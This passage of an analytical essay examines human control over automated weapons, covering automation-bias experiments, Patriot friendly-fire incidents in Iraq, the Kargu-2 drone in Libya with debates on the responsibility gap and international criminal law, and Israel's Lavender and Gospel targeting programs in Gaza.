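American policy has long required "positive human control" over automated air and missile defences. Hawley says nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and officials may consider the requirement met when there is "a warm body" at the controls. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automated in practice.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

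Researchers have tested how readily people defer to machines, mostly by giving people a machine's advice to accept or reject. That task is closer to the work of American staff who use the Maven targeting software than to that of a Patriot crew in automatic mode, but the experiments help show when people stop checking.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) describes an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, they did ten scored ones, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden plane. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. They were told that it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. When the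 adviser was an AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these percentages measure the adviser's influence rather than automation bias.

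A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

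This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025, while AI was spreading quickly. The cadets were also no better at using good advice: they failed to follow correct recommendations in 44.4 per cent of trials, against 45.1 per cent for civilians, although some may have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

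People deferred to advice far more often when they had nothing to check it against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 135 people played drone operators. Each saw eight images flash past, each marked enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, which the participant had to recall. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases and their accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards than before. The robot's humanlike manner may have contributed, but a Patriot crew with a symbol on the screen and a few seconds to decide is arguably in a similar position.

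Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and all four used experts doing tasks from their own field. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, so some of the bias may come from hurrying. A Patriot crew has a stake in the answer, but when the track is heading for its own position, fear makes the crew more inclined to fire.

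Time pressure makes it harder to review a machine's recommendations well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases, and participants relied more on the AI when they faced a countdown. Measuring accuracy alone may also miss the machine's influence. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), lay participants who received AI recommendations shifted towards a looser standard of evidence, while those who judged alone stayed cautious. A weapon operator with a looser standard could launch more often on weak evidence.

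A machine's good record can encourage mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Their cadets were also influenced by what they heard about the adviser, and changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed it had been extensively tested. Relying on such a description is sensible if it is true. The Army had told Patriot crews to trust their system, so soldiers who adjust their trust to what they are told would have trusted it. Kahn and colleagues also argue that when procedures call for more reliance on an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault rather than the operator.

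### When a person is too slow

Automatic missile defence can still be justified. In Iraq, command had assigned Patriot in advance the narrow task of protecting designated areas against ballistic missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened those areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. The nine missiles killed no coalition troops and did no damage. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a mass attack, in which human operators could not keep up. Operators who distrust the system and interfere too often could also let missiles through.

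The trouble in Iraq was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the thirty days in which Patriot faced those nine missiles, and the board estimated that its radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were one million observations and the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 100,000, it would show ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every missile symbol would be wrong more often than right. In a barrage of 500 missiles, the same ten errors would make up only 2 per cent of the symbols. The advice to trust the system might therefore have been reasonable in the war for which the Army designed the automatic mode but dangerous in Iraq.

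The board recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley's evidence suggests that this will help only if they also have the expertise, information and time to use it. Some other remedies depend less on vigilance in the final minute, because people can decide on them and check them days in advance. Planners can limit the classification criteria to weapons the enemy is known to have, as the British board wanted, and set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, as the American board proposed.

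Adding a human decision before firing can also defeat the weapon's purpose. After White's death the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

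## The Kargu-2 drone in Libya, 2020: who answers when a machine chooses

After the Patriot shootings, investigators could find out who had been at the screens and what they had seen. In March 2021 a United Nations report suggested that a weapon in Libya might have attacked retreating soldiers with nobody at a screen. The weapon was the Kargu-2, a four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. One soldier can carry it, and it dives at its target and explodes. Some news outlets reported that an autonomous drone might have killed people for the first time. The UN report does not establish that, but it drew attention to a question philosophers had debated since 2004, about who would answer for an unlawful killing by such a weapon.

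### What the UN Panel wrote

The Security Council has banned arms deliveries to Libya since 2011, and a Panel of Experts investigates breaches. In 2019 the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a warlord from the east, besieged Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. Turkey sent frigates, air-defence guns, drones and military advisers to the government. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister announced an offensive, and by early June his troops had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital.

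The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described this retreat in a 548-page report, and two of its sentences made the news. In the first, the panel wrote that large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. It counted the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions among these autonomous systems. In the second, it wrote that the systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

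Because of the "or", the wording does not tie any particular attack to a Kargu-2. The experts also did not write that any drone had flown without a data link, and a weapon that can attack without one may still have one. They gave no date for the attacks. Press reports put them in March 2020, but the Panel said only that they came after the announcement of 27 March. Its table of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date the Panel identified the Kargu-2 delivery, and lists the drone simply as a "loitering munition".

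They also did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, as NPR noted in a story that WRVO (2021) carried. The next paragraph of the report does mention "significant casualties". A journalist at The Verge took this to refer to Haftar's troops, in an article that Petra Rešlová reprints for law students in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But the phrase directly follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to them. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out at the time that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon.

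The experts cited no specific source for either sentence. A footnote to their whole account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. Olivier Dujardin, of the French research centre CF2R, doubted that any of these people could have known whether the drones had a data link. In Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, he explained that a witness would have needed equipment to intercept radio signals and advance knowledge of the drone's frequencies. He suspected the experts had extrapolated from STM's sales literature.

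According to Dujardin, an operator normally selects a person or vehicle on a tablet and orders the attack. The drone then follows the target and dives by itself, while the operator keeps the link and can cancel. Because it steers itself, the drone is easy to fly and can complete an attack if jamming cuts the link in the last few seconds. If operators in Libya worked this way, people chose the targets, and the Kargu-2 was closer to a heat-seeking missile than to an autonomous weapon.

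Zachary Kallenborn, one of the two writers who first reported the UN passage, thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. But he also said in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that nobody knew whether a Kargu-2 had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that an observer on the ground could not have told an autonomous drone from any other.

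### What the maker said

STM has described the drone differently at different times. In sales text published in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), the company offered autonomous and manual modes, listed people among the possible targets and promised an "autonomous and precise hit". After the UN report, its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before impact. According to the EurAsian Times, he said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart. The Turkish official İsmail Demir also denied the report, but conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could field such a capability. Turkish military sources said in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) that forces in Libya had used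 Kargu-2s several times, and that the drones flew to the area autonomously but operators decided whether to strike.

STM now tells buyers on its product page, *KARGU*, that the operator fully performs the strike. Yet in May 2026 STM (2026) announced that twenty Kargus, launched by a single operator in a Turkish military exercise, had detected, classified and attacked targets with live warheads. Güleryüz, who had said in 2021 that a person should be in the loop, called this "fully autonomous destruction of targets". The software's abilities in 2026 are weak evidence of what it did in Libya six years earlier. STM has a motive for both descriptions, since autonomy attracts customers and the claim that an operator is in control reassures investigators. UNIDIR's analyst gave little weight to a contractor's claims about artificial intelligence or to a user's assurance that a human was in the loop.

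The evidence suggests that the drone served the government's forces. The Panel described a war of attrition meant to wear down Haftar's ground units. That aim did not depend on the Kargu-2, since the forces also had howitzers, rockets and larger drones, and nothing suggests that they fought in order to use it. STM also benefited, and now advertises the drone as "combat proven" and counts fifteen countries as customers. It remains unknown who or what chose the targets, and whether anyone could have called off an attack.

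### A wounded man on the coast road

To fill in the missing facts, suppose a government commander hears that Haftar's men are retreating along the coast road. She orders an operator to launch a Kargu-2 with its data link off and set it to attack any armed person on a two-kilometre stretch. A fighter lies unconscious beside a burnt-out truck, his rifle still strapped across his chest. The law protects him because he is *hors de combat*, out of the fight through injury. The drone's software classifies him as armed, and the drone kills him.

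In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu wrote that software might recognise surrender when a man throws down his weapon. But image processing may not detect that someone is unconscious, he added, and a wounded man may be unable to let go of his rifle. Older loitering munitions rarely posed this difficulty because most home in on radar signals, which people do not emit. In August 2021 the ICRC told the expert group in Geneva that states should prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people.

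### Matthias: nobody had enough control

Andreas Matthias coined the phrase in *The responsibility gap* (2004) and applied it to machines in general. His examples are lifts, a Mars rover, a program that diagnoses lung cancer and a robot dog.

1. We can justly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the particular facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
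2. With ordinary machines, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it answers for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a given case.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility justly.

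A candle illustrates the second step. You are responsible if you burn your house down with it, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. The rover illustrates the third step, because it photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses those records to steer. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no wrong command, and the programmer can reply that the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

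The third step fits the Kargu-2 poorly. STM advertises that the drone carries machine-learning algorithms but does not claim that they keep learning in flight. If the software stays fixed after delivery, STM or a buyer can test it on thousands of pictures of wounded men. Matthias would answer that a neural network, a program that stores what it has learned as millions of numerical weights, is still a black box. Its makers can observe how it handles test images but cannot directly inspect what it has learned, so they may still fail to foresee a particular mistake.

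Tests can still show how often the software makes mistakes. Suppose it takes one wounded man in fifty for a fighter. Nobody can predict whether it will make this mistake about the man by the truck, but a commander who sends out a hundred drones, each of which will come across one wounded man, should expect two unlawful deaths. The dispute is mainly about whether she has "control" over those deaths. Matthias requires her to know the particular facts, and she doesn't. In everyday life we require less, and blame a driver who speeds past a school without knowing which child will step into the road.

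Matthias's own examples support this. The cancer program's designers could not eliminate errors, so they made it much more likely to flag a healthy patient than to miss a tumour. A weapon's designers similarly have to set the confidence level its software must reach before it attacks, and sparing a real fighter is the less dangerous error. Matthias also allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of the dangers. By that principle, if STM knew the error rate and did not disclose it, the company would be responsible for more than a faulty manual.

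### Sparrow: programmer, commander, machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war and drew a stronger conclusion. He started from the just war principle that a force may fight only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have signalled their surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered who could be held responsible in the pilot's place.

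The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system would sometimes attack the wrong people, in which case the buyer accepted the risk. If the machine is really autonomous, it will also make choices that the programmers did not foresee or control. Sparrow thought blaming them for those choices was as unfair as blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commander gave the order, and officers already answer for shells that miss. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less her order determines what happens. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (John Danaher, 2017) quotes a passage in which Sparrow accepted that an army could insist on holding the officer responsible, though officers would then sometimes bear the entire responsibility for actions they could not control.

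Sparrow argued that we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because we cannot punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this "no appropriate subject of punishment". Taking apart the Kargu-2 that killed the wounded man would punish nobody, even if it had not already blown itself up. Having ruled out all three candidates, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

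Sparrow's argument depends on a machine independent enough to relieve people of blame but not enough of a person to take it on. The Kargu-2 does not fit that description. A program that mistakes a wounded man for a fighter has made a classification error, not a judgment about the burden of keeping prisoners. The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) explicitly classes existing weapons as tools, however much they do after someone switches them on, and places any machine with something like moral agency in a different category.

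Sparrow's just-war principle is also open to doubt. Nobody faced discipline for the deaths of the two Tornado airmen, yet few people would conclude that the coalition had no right to use Patriot. Applied strictly, the principle could also lead to more deaths. In a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints, the UN investigator Christof Heyns set out the case for comparing such machines with the soldiers who would otherwise do the killing. If tired, frightened soldiers shot one wounded enemy in ten and the drone shot one in fifty, the soldiers would still be preferable under Sparrow's principle, because a court could try them.

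### What a court would have to prove

Most replies to Matthias and Sparrow try to show that somebody was at fault after all. Moral fault is not enough for a conviction, so each reply must also be tested against criminal law. The International Criminal Court can hear cases from Libya because the Security Council referred the country to it in 2011, in the same resolution that imposed the arms embargo. Killing someone who is *hors de combat* is a war crime. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, prosecutors must normally prove intent and knowledge. For a death, this means that the accused wanted it or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have held that knowing the death might happen is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was less strict and accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians.

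*Sending the drone was already a wrong.* Nasu denied that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because commanders always answer for the weapons they use. The law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish lawful targets from protected people, and commanders can confine a drone to places without civilians. He added that a commander who uses a drone knowing that it cannot spare the wounded may in effect be ordering that no quarter be given, which is a crime. This argument holds for a commander who has read the test results and sends the drones anyway. It is weaker for one who never asked for the results, since she lacked the knowledge that Article 30 requires. Keeping the drone away from civilians would also not have saved the man by the truck, because a retreating army leaves wounded men behind.

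In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the philosopher Michael Robillard argued that Sparrow's idea of a machine that makes its own decisions but can't be responsible for them is incoherent. If the machine makes genuine decisions, it is an agent and can bear responsibility for them. If it doesn't, its "decisions" were made earlier by the people who designed, programmed and deployed it, and we should divide responsibility among them as we do in any joint undertaking. UNIDIR's analyst took a similar view of Libya, where the operators had at least "programmed" the drones for their mission, which he counted as a form of human control.

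Robillard's reply seems right as an account of what happened on the coast road. An engineer decided how sure the software had to be, an official bought it, and the commander chose the road and switched off the link. But criminal intent has to exist in one person's mind. The engineer knew the software misjudged one wounded man in fifty but had never heard of this road. The commander knew there would be wounded men on the road but didn't know the error rate. Together they had the knowledge needed for a conviction, but neither had all of it. Robillard's reply therefore shows that moral responsibility exists, but a prosecutor still has nobody to charge.

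*A commander can control an outcome without controlling every detail of it.* In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejected the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and argued that they can be morally responsible because they are in command. The commander on the coast road decided whether the drone flew, where, for how long and against what, though she did not pick out the wounded man. If she had kept the link on, her operator might have seen that he wasn't moving. He would have lived if she had acted differently, but that alone doesn't make her responsible, since it is also true of the mechanic who charged the battery. Unlike the mechanic, she had authority over the risk and a duty to find out about it.

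Command responsibility, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, has an advantage in this case because "should have known" is easier to prove than the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires. But the doctrine was written for human subordinates and applies awkwardly to a machine.

Suppose the commander sends a soldier instead of a drone. The soldier has shot wounded men before, and she should have read the reports about him but hasn't. If he deliberately kills the man by the truck, he commits a war crime, and a court can convict her for failing to prevent it. Now suppose she sends the drone without reading its test report. The drone has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which Article 28 could hold her responsible. She isn't liable under Article 30 either, because she was unaware of the danger. She is equally careless in both cases, but she risks an international conviction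 only if she sends the soldier. The operator could be the subordinate whose crime Article 28 requires if he knew what the drone would do, but perhaps nobody had told him either.

This gap is narrower than the one Sparrow described because it covers only careless commanders. Those who acted knowingly are already liable, and those who took every reasonable step may deserve no punishment. National law can partly fill the gap, since many countries punish soldiers for negligent killing or dereliction of duty. States could also make it an offence to deploy such a weapon without examining how it fails. The commander would then stand trial for her own negligence, and the court would not need to treat the drone as her subordinate.

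A state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), accepted that an autonomous weapon might do something that looks like a war crime even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She compared the problem to industrial accidents, which pushed courts to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for injury. She proposed treating serious violations by such weapons as "war torts", for which the state is responsible. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, apply the same reasoning to cyberattacks. They explain that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a machine carries out the act.

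Of the four replies, this one has the least trouble with intent, because it doesn't require proof of any. But somebody must still establish whose drone it was. If the Tripoli government's soldiers launched it, Libya would owe the dead man's family compensation. If Turkish soldiers did, Turkey would. If Turkey only supplied the drone and the training, its responsibility for the attack itself would be much harder to prove. Nayak and colleagues note that the International Court of Justice, in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, found that even equipping an armed group, choosing its targets and planning its operations did not make the group's acts those of the state. A rich government might also treat compensation as a running cost and leave the software unchanged.

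### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

Matthias deliberately treated moral and legal responsibility together, and much of the later disagreement comes from not separating them. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four responsibility gaps. One concerns culpability, two concern people's ability to explain what a system did, either to one another or to the public, and one concerns the duty of engineers and others to prevent harm. The case of the man on the coast road is clearer if we separate blame, legal liability and the duty to explain.

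Autonomous weapons don't create a general gap in *blame*. A commander who ignores a known error rate deserves blame, and so does a company that conceals one. If careful testing had shown no problem and the drone failed anyway, nobody would deserve blame, but the same is true when a brake fails after a proper inspection. The greater risk is that blame will be spread thinly over many people or fall on the most junior of them.

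*Legal liability* describes the gap in international criminal law that protects careless commanders. State responsibility has no equivalent gap on paper, since a machine's act counts as the act of the force that fielded it, but it is difficult to enforce. The Panel held Turkey responsible for delivering Kargu-2s in breach of the embargo, and complained that Turkey had not given detailed answers to its enquiries about arms shipments. No public inquiry seems to have examined the attacks themselves. Investigations can go further when the dead are known. The annexes to the same report list the cadets who died in an attack on Tripoli's military college in January 2020, and a year later a committee of the government's army announced that it had begun preliminary investigations with a view to prosecution.

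*The duty to explain* falls on the force that launched the drone, through the officer who ordered the launch, whether or not anyone is to blame. A principle in the Geneva drafts, that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, supports this. But the force may be unable to carry out the duty. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that once software selects and attacks targets, the chain of responsibility becomes "harder to reconstruct". The Patriot inquiries could question surviving crews, even though no data recorder had worked. A Kargu-2 destroys itself when it attacks, and with the link off it sends back no images. The most that could survive on the ground is a record of who launched it, in which mode, over what area and against what kind of target. Such a record lets the force say who made each of those choices. Without it, the force may be unable to establish even whether a person or the drone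 selected the man by the truck.

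## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza: human approval of machine-made target lists

The Israeli military and its critics agree that people approved the air strikes in Gaza, but they disagree about what those people checked. The dispute concerns two programs, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) and Lavender. Israeli intelligence used both in the war that began when Hamas and its allies attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. By February 2026, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 72,000 Palestinian dead.

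### What each program does

The Gospel recommends buildings and other physical objects as targets. It combines data from many intelligence sources and points an analyst to places that may be linked to an armed group. Intelligence officers quoted by The Conversation said it raised their output from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day. Another program, Fire Factory, speeds up strike planning. IEMed (2025) dates it to the 2021 fighting in Gaza.

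In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister outlet Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) reports that the Lavender program gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, trained Lavender on data about known members, and the program looks for similar features in everyone else. In a 2021 book, the unit's commander gave examples such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often. Many civilians do these things too, especially in a war, so a high score depends on several features occurring together.

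In Woodcock and Rehak's interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabelled learning. The program trains on examples of known members and a large group of people nobody has classified, so it does not need a set of confirmed civilians. That is convenient for an army that knows some of its enemies, but it makes mistakes hard to measure, because an unclassified person with a high score could be an undiscovered fighter or a civilian with similar habits.

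According to Abraham, other software then tracked the people Lavender had marked. One program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed the house, usually at night.

### Six officers and the military's reply

Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used these systems during the war. He shared their accounts with The Guardian, so its article *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) is not independent confirmation. Some of the main claims have stronger support than others.

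| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack |
| It was right about 90 per cent of the time | Officers describing an unpublished internal check of several hundred names | Nobody may identify a target from the database alone |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on a name | B., a senior officer, describing his own work | An analyst must examine every target independently |
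| A strike on a junior militant could kill 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, each giving one of the figures | Commanders assess each strike separately |
| A strike on a senior commander could kill more than 100 | Several officers, one recalling a particular strike | Same reply |

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published its own account in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence. It says an analyst who receives a suggestion from Lavender or the Gospel must examine its basis, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after hearing legal and other advice. In an earlier statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military also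 denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. Abraham obtained a recording and the slides. The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He did not name the system, and he stressed that people make the decisions.

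On the other points, the two accounts may differ because the military mostly explains what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Abraham's sources say that about two weeks in, the army gave them permission to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Both accounts could be true if the army relaxed its rules in practice. Records of how long each officer had a file open and what he looked at could settle the matter. But Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out in The National (2024) that Israel had not given outsiders access to its system and warned against jumping to conclusions.

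Some later evidence supports parts of the testimony. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people for an investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald, and those familiar with the military's practices said the military had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's methods, though Abraham also reported the earlier testimony.

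The officers also contradict one another about timing. One officer, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the army gave permission to rely on Lavender about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that the tracking list did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, few strikes can have followed the loosest procedure. The 37,000 figure is the number of people Lavender marked, and the reports do not give the number bombed.

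### What 20 seconds can catch

If a tenth of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list are wrong, the system marked 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 hours, or 26 days for one officer working eight-hour shifts. If each name received an hour instead, fifty officers working the same shifts would need about three months.

But more time would have made little difference if the officers had kept doing the same check. According to Abraham's sources, they only confirmed that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and they could do this by listening to his voice. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from a militant giving his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. These men would all pass the check, which would mainly catch a phone given to a wife or sister.

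B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This goes further than automation bias. Participants in the experiments discussed with the Patriot shootings could freely reject the machine's advice, but the officers said their superiors told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order.

The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the sampling error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of people wrongly marked could be between 2,400 and 5,000. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 were correct, Lavender had identified 33,300 militants, but the Guardian gives a pre-war estimate of only 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. Members of Islamic Jihad would account for some of the excess, but Lavender would still have had to identify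 nearly every fighter in Gaza. It seems more likely that the estimate was too low, or that the checkers accepted people with some tie to Hamas who did not fight.

### Moving the threshold

Lavender's score does not by itself make anyone a target. Somebody has to decide how high a score is high enough, and that decision affects both the length of the list and the share of mistakes on it. Suppose the program scores 500,000 men, of whom 30,000 are fighters. With invented but plausible numbers, the result might look like this:

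| Lowest score marked | Names on the list | Fighters | Other men | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 70 | 30,000 | 26,000 | 4,000 | 13% |
| 60 | 50,000 | 29,000 | 21,000 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 adds 20,000 names, but only 3,000 of them are fighters. Most of the fighters are already on the list by then, the men who remain resemble them less, and far more civilians than fighters are left to draw from. A sample check at a threshold of 80 would find the program 95 per cent accurate, and an officer who relied on that figure at 60 would badly overestimate its accuracy.

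Something like this may have happened in Gaza. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept demanding more. He added that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. He said the number of people on the list changed constantly and peaked at 37,000. The 90 per cent result therefore cannot have held for every version of the list, and it probably overstated the accuracy of the longest one.

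People also influenced the scores by choosing the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The calls and contacts of a civil defence worker would then count as signs of being a fighter. Raising the threshold would not reliably remove such people, because the program would have learned to give them high scores.

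### Suchman on accuracy and legitimacy

Even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not settle who may be killed. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that armed forces confuse two kinds of accuracy: whether a weapon hits the designated person or object, and whether that person or object is a legitimate target. Improving the first does not improve the second. She was writing about American drone strikes, where enemies wore no uniform and analysts relied on people's behaviour and associations to identify them.

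Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) extends the argument to Gaza. Engineers measure a learning program against "ground truth", a set of examples that people have labelled. If those people labelled civil defence workers as operatives, a program that marks every civil defence worker in Gaza as an operative will score very well. One of Abraham's sources raised the same difficulty when he asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, is a Hamas operative. That is a question about what the law allows, so it cannot be settled with more phone data. The Israeli military says that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, but the ICRC has long held that only members whose continuing role is to fight lose their protection.

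Greater accuracy also cannot improve the decision about how many civilian deaths to allow. Suppose the air force bombs a hundred houses, and each strike kills the marked man and five members of his family. If ten of the men were marked by mistake, 510 civilians die. If Lavender made no mistakes and officers replaced those ten men with real fighters, 500 civilians would still die. If officers cancelled the ten strikes instead, 450 would still die.

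Officers said the army fixed these limits in advance for each category of target. B. remembered a limit of fifteen for a junior militant in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that fifteen deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that a force cannot set a number for a category and assume it will be lawful every time. A general quoted by +972 said that in the American campaign against Islamic State, the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill fifteen needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

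The estimates that officers compared with these limits were also unreliable. Abraham's sources said that software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. A house with ten registered residents in a half-empty district would count as five people. But families who flee often crowd into the houses still standing. If twenty people from three families were sheltering there, the strike would exceed a limit of fifteen, even though the estimate put it within the limit. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

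Defenders of such tools reply that people misidentify targets too. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Suchman quotes, argued in 2021 that misidentification is the biggest cause of mistaken attacks. He thought AI would probably reduce it, but called this a hypothesis "to be proven". The Israeli military says its tools give analysts more sources and more recent information. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

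Suchman objects that automation repeats and amplifies the categories people have built into the data. That is a good objection where the category is wrong, but many of the mistakes B. described were cases of mistaken identity. When a militant gives his phone to his brother, everybody agrees that the brother is not the intended target. A program that compared voices, locations and family records might detect the change, and an analyst could then take the brother off the list. In such cases, better information could save lives without anyone settling the legal question.

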